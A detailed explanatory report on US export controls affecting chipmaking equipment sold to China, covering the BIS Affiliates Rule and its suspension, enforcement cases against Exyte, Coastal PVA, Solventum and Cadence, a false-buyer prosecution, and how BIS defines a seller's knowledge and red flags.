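### How control without ownership escapes

The rule depends on ownership, not control, as the fourth case shows. West could choose Newfab's directors, run its factory and buy everything it makes, and the rule would still not cover Newfab. BIS confirmed this in its guidance, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. A large minority stake or a shared board is a red flag that calls for more checks, but the seller can ship without a licence if those checks resolve the concern and no other control applies. BIS can also list Newfab by name. It has asked the public whether the ownership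 threshold should be lower.

The fifth case is a bigger weakness because it involves actual sister companies. The law firm Thompson Hine explains in *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that the Affiliates Rule covers companies owned by a listed company, but not the listed company's own parent. The rule therefore doesn't extend to a sister company through an unlisted parent. The Shenzhen investment company owned both PXW and SwaySure. Even if the rule had been in force in 2022, PXW's listing would not have restricted SwaySure unless BIS had also listed the investment company.

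It is also unclear whether the rule would cover AMIES, since SMEE appears to own none of it. The rule would have covered SMEE's two subsidiaries until SMEE sold them. It would have more effect on the SMIC buildings. If SMIC's listed companies own at least half of the company running the unlisted building, that company would no longer be treated separately.

The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule but said Chinese companies "do not need official corporate links" to help one another evade controls, and the committee's examples largely support this. The rule works best against a listed company that creates subsidiaries, and much less well against a government that owns several companies and can direct them all.

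### Red Flag 29

The Affiliates Rule also changes what happens when a seller can't find out who owns a customer. Under Red Flag 29, a seller that knows a customer has a listed owner has "an affirmative duty" to determine the size of the stake. If the seller can't, it must treat the customer as covered by the rule and get any licence the owner's listing requires, unless an exception applies.

If Newfab's records show West as a shareholder but not the size of its stake, the Ohio manufacturer can no longer assume that listed companies own less than 50 percent of Newfab. It has to apply for a licence and explain to BIS how it tried to find the figure. If BIS establishes that listed companies do own less than 50 percent, it returns the application because their ownership does not trigger a licence requirement.

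If the seller doesn't know that Newfab has a listed owner, Red Flag 29 doesn't apply, but the Affiliates Rule still does. BIS says it can hold the seller strictly liable if listed companies turn out to own half of Newfab. Checking names against the government's screening list would no longer be enough, because that list doesn't identify all the affiliates.

ArentFox Schiff asked how much checking BIS expects when nothing looks suspicious, and how BIS will decide an application if its own officials can't determine the ownership. Both questions are fair, since a company's ownership may run through several layers of private funds, and BIS itself acknowledged that ownership data is hard to get in some countries.

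BIS expected the changes to produce only 245 extra licence applications a year. That seems low for a rule covering affiliates of every company on the Entity List, when Applied Materials alone had filed more than 100 for SMIC's group. The estimate may be low because many sellers would drop an affected customer instead of applying for a licence that BIS would probably refuse.

### Six weeks in force

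On 1 November 2025, after trade talks with China, the White House announced that it would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. The suspension took effect on 10 November. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule was to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

The day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will return then unless BIS replaces it or extends the suspension again. Public comments played no part in either suspension, though BIS says it will consider them in future rulemaking.

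For now, Red Flag 29 doesn't require sellers to calculate ownership percentages, and a company that West owns outright isn't subject to West's restrictions unless BIS lists it too. The older warnings about fronts, shared addresses and goods meant for a listed company still apply. The suspension doesn't appear to excuse unlicensed sales made while the rule was in force, so a shipment to a listed company's subsidiary in October 2025 could still be a violation.

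The short suspensions make it hard for toolmakers to plan. A large machine can take months to build and deliver, so a manufacturer that accepts an order from Newfab in December 2026 may need a licence by the time the machine is ready.

### The stricter test for AI chips

The United States already uses a broader test for advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send them to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the buyer is in another country. The test also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

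A Singaporean subsidiary of an unlisted Shenzhen company therefore can't buy the chips without a licence unless an exception applies. The seller doesn't need to check whether BIS has listed the parent or add up the stakes of several shareholders. The licence requirement also covers a new company in Shenzhen from the day it opens, whatever its name.

This test came into doubt because of a change to the rules for AI chips. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for those chips, moved the requirement for the most powerful ones to a different part of the EAR. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new scheme, and some companies then asked whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too.

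On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement was still in force because it predated the scheme. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered products containing the chips.

Officials may have been less certain in private. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described an internal dispute over whether the government had accidentally left a gap. If some officials thought it had, a seller that reached the same conclusion might at least have a case for a lower penalty.

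A Singapore-based company with no Chinese parent can pass the headquarters test even if Chinese investors hold 49 percent of its shares. But the test would have covered the sister companies in Shenzhen and AMIES in Shanghai without anyone having to prove a connection to Huawei or SMEE. If applied to ordinary chipmaking tools, it would also cover every other fab headquartered in China, including those making the older chips that BIS has chosen not to restrict.

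## How have parts and tools passed through distributors, contractors and false buyers?

Listed Chinese fabs have also obtained American goods through companies with no ownership tie to them. In the first four months of 2026, BIS settled three cases over brushes, meters and filtration parts that went to Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List, mostly units of SMIC. The companies it penalised generally knew where the goods were going, and there is no sign that they tried to hide it. A few other cases involve more deception, including a California prosecution over a machine that a Chinese trading company bought in its own name for a listed customer.

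### How ordinary parts reach a fab

Besides chipmaking machines, a fab needs valves, meters, filters and brushes, and many other kinds of factory use similar parts. Manufacturers often sell these parts through local distributors, which find customers, take orders and sometimes hold stock. A contractor building a fab may also order parts from distributors for delivery to the site.

Suppose a Beijing fab is on the Entity List, with a licence required for all items subject to the EAR, and it wants to buy an EAR99 valve made in California. How the companies arrange the sale determines which movement of the valve needs a licence.

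| Arrangement | What needs a licence |
|---|---|
| The distributor takes the order, and the manufacturer ships the valve straight to the fab | The export from California |
| The manufacturer ships the valve to the distributor, knowing that it is for the fab | The export and the distributor's delivery to the fab |
| The manufacturer ships general stock to the distributor, which later sells a valve to the fab | Only the distributor's delivery |
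| A contractor orders a valve from the distributor's stock for the fab | Only the distributor's delivery |

In the last two arrangements, the valve can enter China lawfully and sit in storage for a year before anyone breaks US law. The violation is then a transfer between two addresses in China, which US customs officers can't see and the manufacturer may never hear about.

Fisher-Owens told Kharon that until recently, exporters could require Chinese distributors to disclose the full Chinese names of end users, and their English names if they had any. He thinks this has become harder since the Chinese government responded to American action against independent oil refineries by telling businesses to ignore US sanctions. Some distributors will probably still cooperate because they don't want to lose their American or European suppliers.

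### Parts that were already in China

BIS took action against Exyte, a German engineering group that plans and builds chip factories, over deliveries made entirely within China. Between March 2021 and March 2022, Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 parts to SMIC Beijing, which was on the US Entity List, for a fab under construction. Nobody obtained a licence. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* values the parts at about $2.85 million and classifies them all as EAR99.

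| Part | Number | Total value | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowmeters, which measure the flow of a liquid or gas | 450 | $223,430 | $497 |
| Pressure transmitters | 352 | $327,900 | $932 |
| Flowmeters for exhaust stacks | 75 | $404,957 | $5,399 |
| Programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer | 1 | $212,007 | $212,007 |
| Voltage sag protectors, which keep equipment running through brief dips in power | 6 | $1,681,736 | $280,289 |

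Most of the parts were cheap, but the six voltage sag protectors made up 59 percent of the total value. Even these were ordinary industrial goods rather than specialised chipmaking tools. BIS noted that the parts had various uses, including chip production.

Exyte's Shanghai staff knew that SMIC Beijing was the end user but, according to BIS, did not realise that US law could require a licence when a Chinese distributor delivered goods to a Chinese customer. Exyte's compliance programme did not adequately cover this situation. Fisher-Owens finds the mistake understandable for a German company, because German export controls don't reach as far abroad and a company outside the United States may not think of an in-country transfer as regulated.

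The distributors did not belong to Exyte, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) points out. BIS charged the German company, Exyte Management, with 13 violations. These were for causing or aiding the transfers, because Exyte's subsidiary had not made them. The order neither names nor charges the distributors. Exyte had discovered and investigated the transfers and voluntarily reported them to BIS. It admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $1.5 million.

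### Sellers who knew their customer

Coastal PVA Technology, a small manufacturer in Rocklin, California, had less excuse for overlooking US law. It makes soft polyvinyl alcohol brushes that fabs can use to clean wafers after etching. Between May 2021 and May 2024, it sold $400,088 worth of brushes and related products through two distributors in China to SMIC Beijing and SMIC North, both on the US Entity List. The goods were American and classified as EAR99.

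According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026), Coastal sometimes sent the brushes to a distributor, which passed them on to SMIC, and sometimes sold them through a distributor but shipped them directly to SMIC. Coastal knew each time that the brushes were going to one of the SMIC units. A distributor's involvement in a sale therefore doesn't show that someone was trying to conceal the customer.

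Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures. After BIS contacted the company, a senior executive said Coastal had not known it needed a licence to sell EAR99 goods to these customers. Coastal then stopped the sales. BIS charged the company with 18 violations, this time for engaging in prohibited conduct rather than aiding it.

BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty on Coastal but suspended the full amount for a year. It will waive the penalty if the company commits no further violations, trains its staff and completes an internal audit, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). BIS suspended the penalty because Coastal had shown that its ability to pay was limited, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026). Coastal had to give BIS advance notice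 of the training programme it chose, and it must report any new violations the audit finds.

The government could probably prevent some of these mistakes by explaining the rules to small companies. But *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that official training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen.

Solventum, a medical products company in Minnesota, already held licences to supply SMIC South, so it can't claim the same ignorance. Its Liqui-Cel membrane contactors remove dissolved gases from liquids, such as the very pure water fabs use to rinse wafers. BIS partly suspended the licences in November 2023. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Solventum aided the sale and transfer of 87 contactors to SMIC South without authorisation, according to Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with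 Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026).

Solventum had known since November 2022 that SMIC South was the destination. Its internal order request form and the purchase order both contained "SMSC", an alias that BIS had listed for SMIC South on the Entity List. A search for the company's main name alone could have missed the order, but one that included listed aliases should have found it. BIS concluded that Solventum had actual knowledge of the connection.

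Global Sanctions concludes from the timing that when BIS suspends a licence, the holder should immediately check every order from that customer, including those it has already accepted. Solventum never applied for a separate licence for the order in question.

A second charge concerned nine contactors shipped to Ningbo Semiconductor International, another listed company, on 1 January 2021. BIS had added Ningbo to the list only the previous month, so the sale may have been lawful when the parties agreed to it, but the listing was in force by the time of the shipment.

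Solventum admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $1.6 million. The 96 contactors were worth roughly $1 million, or about $10,000 each, according to Hoodline's *Feds Nail Maplewood's Solventum With $1.6 Million Fine Over China Sales* (2026), which relayed a Star Tribune report. The business was part of 3M when the violations occurred and became a separate company in April 2024.

### Why the penalties exceed the value of some goods

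| Company | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53 percent |
| Solventum | About $1 million | $1.6 million | About 160 percent |
| Coastal | $400,088 | $1.7 million, all suspended | 425 percent |

Coastal's penalty was more than four times the value of its goods because the law sets a maximum for each violation. At the time of these settlements, BIS could seek up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, for each violation. The maximum for Coastal's 18 violations was therefore at least $6.7 million.

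The same formula allows a large penalty for even a small delivery. One of Exyte's 13 violations involved two flowmeters worth a total of $993, and the maximum penalty for it was $374,474. Arnold & Porter put Exyte's total maximum penalty at $5.7 million, twice the value of all the parts. Applying the formula to each charge separately gives a total of about $8.4 million.

### When the named buyer is not the real one

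The clearest proven case of a false buyer involved the DTX-150, a wafer-cutting machine made by Dynatex International in Santa Rosa, California. The machine scores a wafer with a diamond and breaks it along the line. The real customer was Chengdu GaStone Technology, which BIS had placed on the Entity List in August 2014.

Lin Chen, a Chinese citizen, admitted acting for Jiangsu Hantang, a trading company in Nanjing, to obtain the machine for GaStone. By early December 2015 she knew that GaStone couldn't receive it without a licence. About a week later she worked with a co-defendant to arrange the sale and ship the machine to China in Jiangsu Hantang's name, to conceal that GaStone was the end user. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*, which summarises her plea agreement.

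A grand jury indicted Chen in December 2020, but the indictment stayed sealed until after her arrest in Chicago, which the law firm Willkie dates to 24 April 2024. In October 2024 she pleaded guilty to causing an unlawful export, which carried a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The judge scheduled sentencing for 28 January 2025.

The charges against the other defendant, Han Li, remain allegations. Prosecutors accuse Li and Chen of conspiring from 2015 to 2018 to evade the restrictions on GaStone. They say the pair fraudulently presented Jiangsu Hantang as the purchaser and end user, and told Dynatex to keep GaStone's name out of the export information. Prosecutors believed Li was in China when they unsealed the indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme to Illegally Export*. They do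 not accuse Dynatex of wrongdoing in either announcement.

GaStone's machine is a better example of disguise than the three SMIC cases because Chen used the intermediary to hide the customer. A name check on Jiangsu Hantang would not have revealed GaStone. The seller would have needed to ask who would use the machine and have a way to verify the answer.

BIS made a similar but less detailed accusation in September 2025, when it added GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai) to the Entity List. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) states that the two firms acquired US-origin chipmaking equipment for two listed SMIC companies in Beijing without the required licence. Anyone supplying GMC or Jicun now needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial.

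No court has tested this accusation. The notice doesn't identify the machines, the sellers or the dates, so readers can't tell whether GMC and Jicun deceived their suppliers or the suppliers failed to ask obvious questions.

In the same notice, BIS listed four companies in the NetForward group because they posed a risk of diverting goods to listed parties. It made no finding that they had already diverted any. The accusation against GMC and Jicun is therefore more serious, though all six companies now face a licence requirement for everything subject to the EAR.

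A seller's own staff may know who is behind a buyer's false name, so the seller isn't necessarily a victim. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American seller of chip-design software and hardware, agreed to pay BIS $95 million. It admitted 56 violations for sales to China's National University of Defense Technology under the alias Central South CAD Center. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to listed parties, and Cadence had installed some of the equipment on the university's campus, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The case involved tools for designing chips, not parts for a fab.

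### Contractors who may have broken no US law

Foreign companies can also help a restricted fab by building it. In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that subsidiaries of four Taiwanese companies had worked with PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure, three Shenzhen chipmakers linked to Huawei. The Taiwanese companies were Topco Scientific, which resells chip materials; L&K Engineering, which equips cleanrooms; United Integrated Services, which specializes in construction; and Cica-Huntek, which installs chemical supply systems.

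The Taipei Times reported that all four denied breaking the law. L&K said its subsidiary in Suzhou did interior architectural work and laid out electrical lines and pipes, and did not deal in technology or chipmaking equipment that Washington restricted. Cica-Huntek said it had received orders from PXW and Pengxinxu since June 2022 for systems that supply chemicals to their plants, but had never provided them with chipmaking equipment. It planned to continue the contracts.

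Much of this work could have been lawful under US rules, which don't generally restrict Taiwanese staff who design rooms or connect locally made pipes for a Chinese fab. A contractor could therefore help complete a fab that American companies could not supply without permission.

But the denials don't rule out a violation, because a contractor can violate US law without supplying chipmaking equipment. Exyte's flowmeters and voltage sag protectors, for example, were not chipmaking machines. A chemical supply system needs valves and instruments, and American ones could require a licence. BIS added PXW to the Entity List in December 2022, six months after Cica-Huntek began receiving the orders, so a part that needed no Entity List licence at the start of the contract could have needed one later.

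Pengxinxu and SwaySure were not yet on the Entity List in 2023, so a contractor could have supplied them with many EAR99 parts without a licence. The Taipei Times report doesn't identify any American part that any of the four companies delivered, so it offers no evidence of a violation.

Wang Mei-hua, then Taiwan's economic affairs minister, said that as far as she knew, the four companies were not supplying key technology or equipment to Huawei. She explained that Taiwanese law barred companies from providing key technologies to China while investing there. Her statement fits the contractors' account, but it doesn't show whether any of their ordinary parts were subject to US law.

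### Why the record may overstate carelessness

Exyte, Coastal and Solventum all supplied ordinary EAR99 goods, and weak internal controls explain their violations better than concealment does. At least two of them used distributors in China. Applied Materials supplied much more valuable equipment and misread the rules on origin, but it didn't hide the customer's name either. A company that knows which fab is the customer can avoid violations like these by checking the Entity List and holding the order until it has any licence it needs.

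The public cases probably overrepresent careless sellers relative to competent smugglers, so they don't show that most illegal trade happens by mistake. A company that writes SMIC's name or alias on an order is much easier to trace than a distributor that sells a few valves from stock and records a false customer.

They may also overrepresent sales to SMIC. Almost every BIS chip-export case that Kharon reviewed in the spring of 2026 involved SMIC, which is an obvious place for investigators to look because it is large and well known. A smaller fab could use the same distributors and attract less attention.

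Criminal enforcement has focused on chips. In November 2026, the government counted 17 defendants across six investigations into alleged semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). Those cases provide little evidence about the trade in chipmaking tools and parts.

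The record also lags the trade by years. BIS penalised Exyte almost four years after its last delivery, and prosecutors revealed the GaStone case more than eight years after Chen arranged the shipment. Distributors have had time to change their methods since.

When companies voluntarily disclose violations, BIS has historically taken no action or sent a warning letter in nearly all cases, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The firm considers the Exyte case unusual but not unprecedented. In 2024 BIS fined GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, $500,000 after it disclosed 74 shipments of wafers, worth about $17.1 million, to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Integra Technologies paid $3.3 million after disclosing sales of transistors and related products to Russian buyers.

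In June 2026 Bosch, the German engineering company, also agreed to a penalty after disclosing its own violations. It had sold Huawei and its listed affiliates about $72.4 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software that fell under the foreign direct product rule. The penalty was about $36.2 million, half the value of the sales, and BIS cited the case to show the benefits of disclosure. Bosch had an incentive to disclose, since the maximum penalty would have been at least twice the value of the sales.

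A company with a few old sales of cheap parts faces a harder choice. It can report them and risk a penalty larger than the sales were worth, or fix its procedures without reporting them and hope that BIS never asks. Troutman Pepper Locke expects more companies to handle violations internally if BIS becomes more aggressive towards those that come forward.

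## What counts as knowing where the goods are going?

Under the EAR, a seller "knows" that a machine is going to a restricted fab if the seller is aware of a high probability that it is, and BIS can infer that awareness from warning signs the seller ignored or avoided. In the leading recent example, the chip-design company Cadence sold to a listed Chinese military university that was using another name, while technicians were installing Cadence's equipment on the university's campus.

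Some violations don't require knowledge. BIS can penalise a seller for shipping American goods to a listed fab without a licence, even if the seller didn't know who the customer was.

### Certainty and high probability

The definition of knowledge in section 772.1 of the EAR, which BIS quoted in a 2004 proposal to amend it, covers both "positive knowledge" that something is true or substantially certain to happen and "an awareness of a high probability" that it is true or will happen. The same definition applies when a rule uses a variant such as "reason to know" or "reason to believe".

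In the earlier example of the sister fabs East and West, West is on the Entity List and East is not. East has ordered an etching machine from a manufacturer in Ohio. If East's manager writes that the machine will go to West next month, the manufacturer has positive knowledge. Even if nobody mentions West, the manufacturer's sales manager might notice that East has no room for the machine and that East's engineers write from West email addresses. A sales manager who notices both facts is probably aware of a high probability that the machine is for West.

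People rarely write down that they think a customer is lying, so the definition lets BIS infer awareness from two kinds of evidence:

- **Conscious disregard** means that the person knew the relevant facts and carried on anyway. For example, the sales manager sees West's address on the installation form and approves the shipment.
- **Wilful avoidance** means that the person took care not to learn the facts. For example, the sales manager tells the installation team to leave the address blank.

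This standard has been in the EAR since 1996, according to a commentary on NYU's compliance blog. The US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same test since 1988 to reach companies that pay bribes through agents. Export cases raise a similar problem, because a company may prefer not to ask what its distributor does with the goods.

BIS doesn't say what percentage counts as a high probability. The definition of knowledge requires awareness, so a careless seller who never noticed the warning signs should fall outside it. But "reason to know" sounds broader, and BIS sometimes uses it that way. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* refers in one passage to "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence", which is close to ordinary negligence, though the individual charges use the high-probability standard. Cadence settled, so no judge decided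 whether the looser wording would have been enough.

The 2004 proposal would also have created a safe harbour for sellers that dealt properly with red flags. The definition BIS quoted in 2025 still had the old wording.

### Where knowledge matters

The table covers the main rules that earlier sections described.

| Rule | Is knowledge required? | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for high-end 3B001 tools going to China | No | |
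| Entity List requirement for items subject to the EAR | No | |
| Requirement in an is-informed letter | No | The letter itself gives notice |
| Advanced-fab controls in section 744.23 | Yes | That the item is for making chips at an advanced facility; for 3B991 tools, knowing that they are for chipmaking in China is enough if the seller can't tell how advanced the facility is |
| Foreign direct product versions for chipmaking | Yes | That the sale involves the customer, facility or destination that the version covers |
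| US persons rule | Yes | That the item is for a covered Chinese facility, or that a specified high-end tool is going to China |
| Ban on acting with knowledge of a violation | Yes | That a violation has happened or is about to happen in connection with the item |
| Criminal charge | Yes | The facts and, generally, that the conduct was unlawful |

In the Cadence order, BIS based 58 of the 61 charges on what Cadence or its Chinese subsidiary had reason to know. The other three concerned downloads of Cadence software by SMIC, Huawei and the Russian chipmaker Mikron after BIS had listed them. BIS brought these three charges without alleging that anyone at Cadence knew about the downloads. Cadence had procedures for cutting off listed customers, but gaps in its systems allowed the downloads. It didn't give the three companies the keys they needed to use most of the software.

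### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

Applied Materials knew that its ion implanters were going to SMIC and that SMIC was listed, but it mistakenly believed that work in South Korea had made the equipment legally foreign. BIS accepted that this was a misunderstanding but still found 56 violations, because the charges didn't depend on whether Applied knew it was breaking the rules. Coastal's ignorance of the rules for EAR99 brushes was no defence either.

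A mistake of law matters much more in a criminal case. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it violated. A company that sincerely misreads the EAR can therefore owe BIS a large penalty without committing a crime. This may be why the Justice Department closed its inquiry into Applied, though the department has not publicly given a reason.

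The BIS order against Cadence concentrates on what employees knew about the customer, and the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) adds evidence of what they knew about the law. On the day BIS listed the university in February 2015, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff to say that sales to it would need licences. A year later, a regional sales director prepared a presentation that described the university as "embargoed".

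The ban on acting with knowledge of a violation is harder to classify. Someone who knows every fact but misreads the law could argue that they didn't know of any *violation*. BIS seems to think knowing the facts is enough. It charged Cadence's sales under this ban on the ground that staff had reason to know the university was the end user. But some of those employees also knew about the licence requirement, so the case doesn't settle the point.

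### What a seller must do about a red flag

BIS publishes "know your customer" guidance for sellers on red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that should make a seller suspect an improper customer, use or destination. Its examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, and an order that names a freight company as the final destination.

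The guidance sets out roughly these steps:

1. The seller considers whether the information it has received contains any red flags.
2. If there are none, the seller can normally rely on what the customer has told it. It has no general duty to investigate, unless a particular rule requires a check.
3. If there is a red flag, the seller asks about the end use, the end user and the final destination.
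4. The seller then reconsiders everything it knows. If the red flag has an innocent explanation, the sale can go ahead.
5. If the seller is still concerned, it drops the sale or gives BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and waits.

A seller that ships despite an unexplained red flag doesn't automatically have knowledge, but it risks BIS later saying that it did. The guidance also states that it doesn't change or interpret the EAR. A seller that follows every step should be in a good position where a rule requires knowledge, but it has no guaranteed defence if an American machine goes to a listed fab without a licence.

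In December 2024 BIS added eight red flags aimed mainly at chipmaking:

- A fab that makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.
- The final user is uncertain, for instance because a distributor with no factory orders a machine that the supplier normally customises or installs.
- There is doubt about whether anyone obtained a required licence for a machine that the seller is now supposed to service or upgrade.
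- A customer wants service for a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use.
- A new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company.
- A new customer wants something that the supplier designed or modified for a company that is now listed.
- A foreign-made tool in the classes that the December 2024 foreign direct product versions cover contains a chip.
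- The customer's building is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips.

Several of these red flags cover methods described in earlier sections. If the engineers who ran a listed fab reappear at a new company and order the same machines, the supplier has to do more than check the new company's name against the Entity List. AMIES, the lithography company that took over staff and technology from the listed toolmaker SMEE, would probably raise a red flag if any of its technical leaders still worked for SMEE.

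The last red flag closes much of the gap that SMIC's wafer bridge appeared to create. BIS now treats two buildings joined by a bridge or tunnel as a single facility if one of them makes advanced chips. The seller needs an advisory opinion from BIS confirming that the relevant facility's technology isn't advanced, and can't rely on the fab's assurance that the other building makes only older chips.

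BIS doesn't specify what evidence is enough to resolve most red flags. Suppose a distributor in Wuxi orders an etching machine from the Ohio manufacturer, whose engineers normally install such machines. The manufacturer should ask who will use it. If the distributor names a fab, the fab confirms the order, the machine suits the fab's production line and the manufacturer's engineers install it there, the red flag has a reasonable explanation. If the distributor says it will find a buyer later and needs no installation, the manufacturer has more reason for concern than before it asked.

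A seller can't avoid liability by arranging not to learn where its goods are going. BIS warns companies against telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing the end use, and it would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. It can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. A company may therefore be blinding itself, even unintentionally, if its engineers have no way to pass worrying information to its compliance staff.

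### How much is a customer's signature worth?

Sellers often ask customers to sign a statement naming the end user and promising not to pass the goods to a restricted party. The seller can rely on the statement and repeat it in its export documents unless there is a red flag, in which case the seller has to check whether the statement is true.

BIS's 2024 guidance for banks takes a similar approach, according to the law firm MassPoint. Banks generally know less than exporters about the goods, but they can't rely on a customer's assurances if they have reason to know these are false.

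BIS treats it as a red flag when a customer promises that equipment isn't for advanced chips, but fabs use that equipment almost exclusively to make them. The seller then needs to investigate the promise itself. Another red flag is a customer website that advertised advanced production before 7 October 2022, when the controls began, even if the customer has since changed the website.

Cadence obtained two sets of assurances, and neither protected it. In January 2019 it asked its supposed customer to confirm that there was no prohibited end use or end user, but several Cadence employees already had reason to know who the real customer was, so the answer could add little. In late 2020 Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was taking over the account, promised not to let anyone connected with a listed company use the products. BIS still charged Cadence over the transfers to Phytium because the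 products had already reached the university illegally, which a promise about future use could not change.

### What Cadence's staff knew

Cadence's hardware for testing chip designs has the same 3B991 classification as much ordinary chipmaking equipment, so Cadence could send it to many Chinese customers without a licence. After February 2015, it needed a licence to send the hardware to the National University of Defense Technology. BIS had added the university to the Entity List for using American parts to build the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were supporting nuclear weapons work.

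The university had been buying under the name Central South CAD Center, or CSCC, a Cadence customer since 2002. Cadence's records listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which doesn't exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus. BIS didn't add CSCC to the Entity List as an alias until June 2022, so checking the customer's name against the list would not have revealed the connection at the time of the sales.

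Cadence employees had much better evidence than the name.

| Staff | What they saw, wrote or did |
|---|---|
| Head of sales in China | Told colleagues in May 2015 to write "CSCC" in English and use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive" |
| Sales staff in China | Issued training invitations to "CSCC" customers on the basis that the university would pay their expenses |
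| Account executive | Told a professor in January 2016 that Cadence could keep using the CSCC name or use any other |
| Technicians | Visited the campus to install and repair hardware; one described a "military based campus" |
| Vice-president for Asia Pacific | Wrote in 2016 that CSCC designed chips for TianHe, the supercomputer behind the university's listing |
| Credit manager | Reported in April 2020 that there was "literally nothing about them in English" |

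The finance staff were worried about late payments, not export controls. They dealt with the credit problem and let the sales continue. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC after the credit manager's remark.

Some Cadence employees hid CSCC's connection to the Chinese military. In October 2019, a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the Chinese military. Employees also had a financial reason to keep the account. In 2020, commissions that may have come from CSCC sales made up almost half of the account executive's pay. Until 2019, Cadence had only one export control officer.

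Cadence's compliance team found the problem in 2020, when it reviewed Chinese customers after a change to the military end-use rules. The team found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files contained university email addresses and showed that Cadence hardware was on the campus. Cadence closed the account in September. It then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, although one employee described the two as "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and design technology but stopped before moving any hardware. BIS listed Phytium in April 2021.

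Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* lists shared personnel, equipment on the campus and the near-matching address among the facts that established reason to know. A slightly wrong address could be a typing error, and a university researcher might also work for a separate company. Together, these facts were much harder to explain innocently, especially once technicians had seen where the equipment was.

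Carlson (2025) argues in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* that BIS's settlement with Cadence rested on awareness of a high probability, and that BIS had begun using its full definition of knowledge more aggressively. The wording of the order supports this. But the evidence would probably have met a stricter test too, since Cadence admitted in its plea agreement that its Chinese subsidiary knew CSCC was an alias. A case with only the bad address and the missing financial records would better test how far BIS can take the lower standard.

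In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit export control violations. The 56 sales and loans to CSCC were worth about $45.3 million. The criminal penalties were $117.8 million, consisting of a $72.5 million fine and forfeiture of the $45.3 million, plus three years' probation. BIS imposed a separate $95.3 million penalty. Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues calculate in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* that, after DOJ and BIS credited some payments to each other, the combined total was $140.6 million, about three times the value of the goods.

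The compliance staff's ignorance didn't protect Cadence from liability, because the company accepted responsibility for what its employees knew and did. Prosecutors did reduce its penalty for cooperating and improving its controls.

### How a letter settles the question

BIS can avoid an argument about what a seller knew by telling the seller in writing that a sale needs a licence. It did this for sales to CSCC in November 2021, more than a year after Cadence had closed the account. BIS could rely on the risk of CSCC acting as a front for the university, without proving that it was one. It told Cadence that this risk was unacceptable, according to the Department of Justice's *Information*, the document that set out the criminal charge.

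The April 2026 letters about Hua Hong dealt with doubts about what two fabs would make. One was Fab 6, which officially made only older chips. The other, 8a, didn't appear on the company's website, and sources believed it was still under construction, according to Reuters' *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* (2026). A test of whether a seller knows that a fab makes advanced chips is hard to apply when the fab doesn't yet make any.

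The evidence about Fab 6 had changed before the letters arrived. In March 2026 Reuters reported that 7-nanometre development had begun there the previous year, with help from the toolmaker SiCarrier. Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business was aiming for a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. A supplier that read the report probably had a red flag, whatever the website said. But a press report based on unnamed sources might not have given the supplier knowledge, and it could have spent weeks trying to find out more.

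Companies that received the letters needed a licence for the tools and materials covered, even if they sincerely believed that Fab 6 made only older chips. They no longer had to decide whether to believe the website or the press. A source told Reuters that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if a plant they supplied was under construction or being refitted for more advanced chips.

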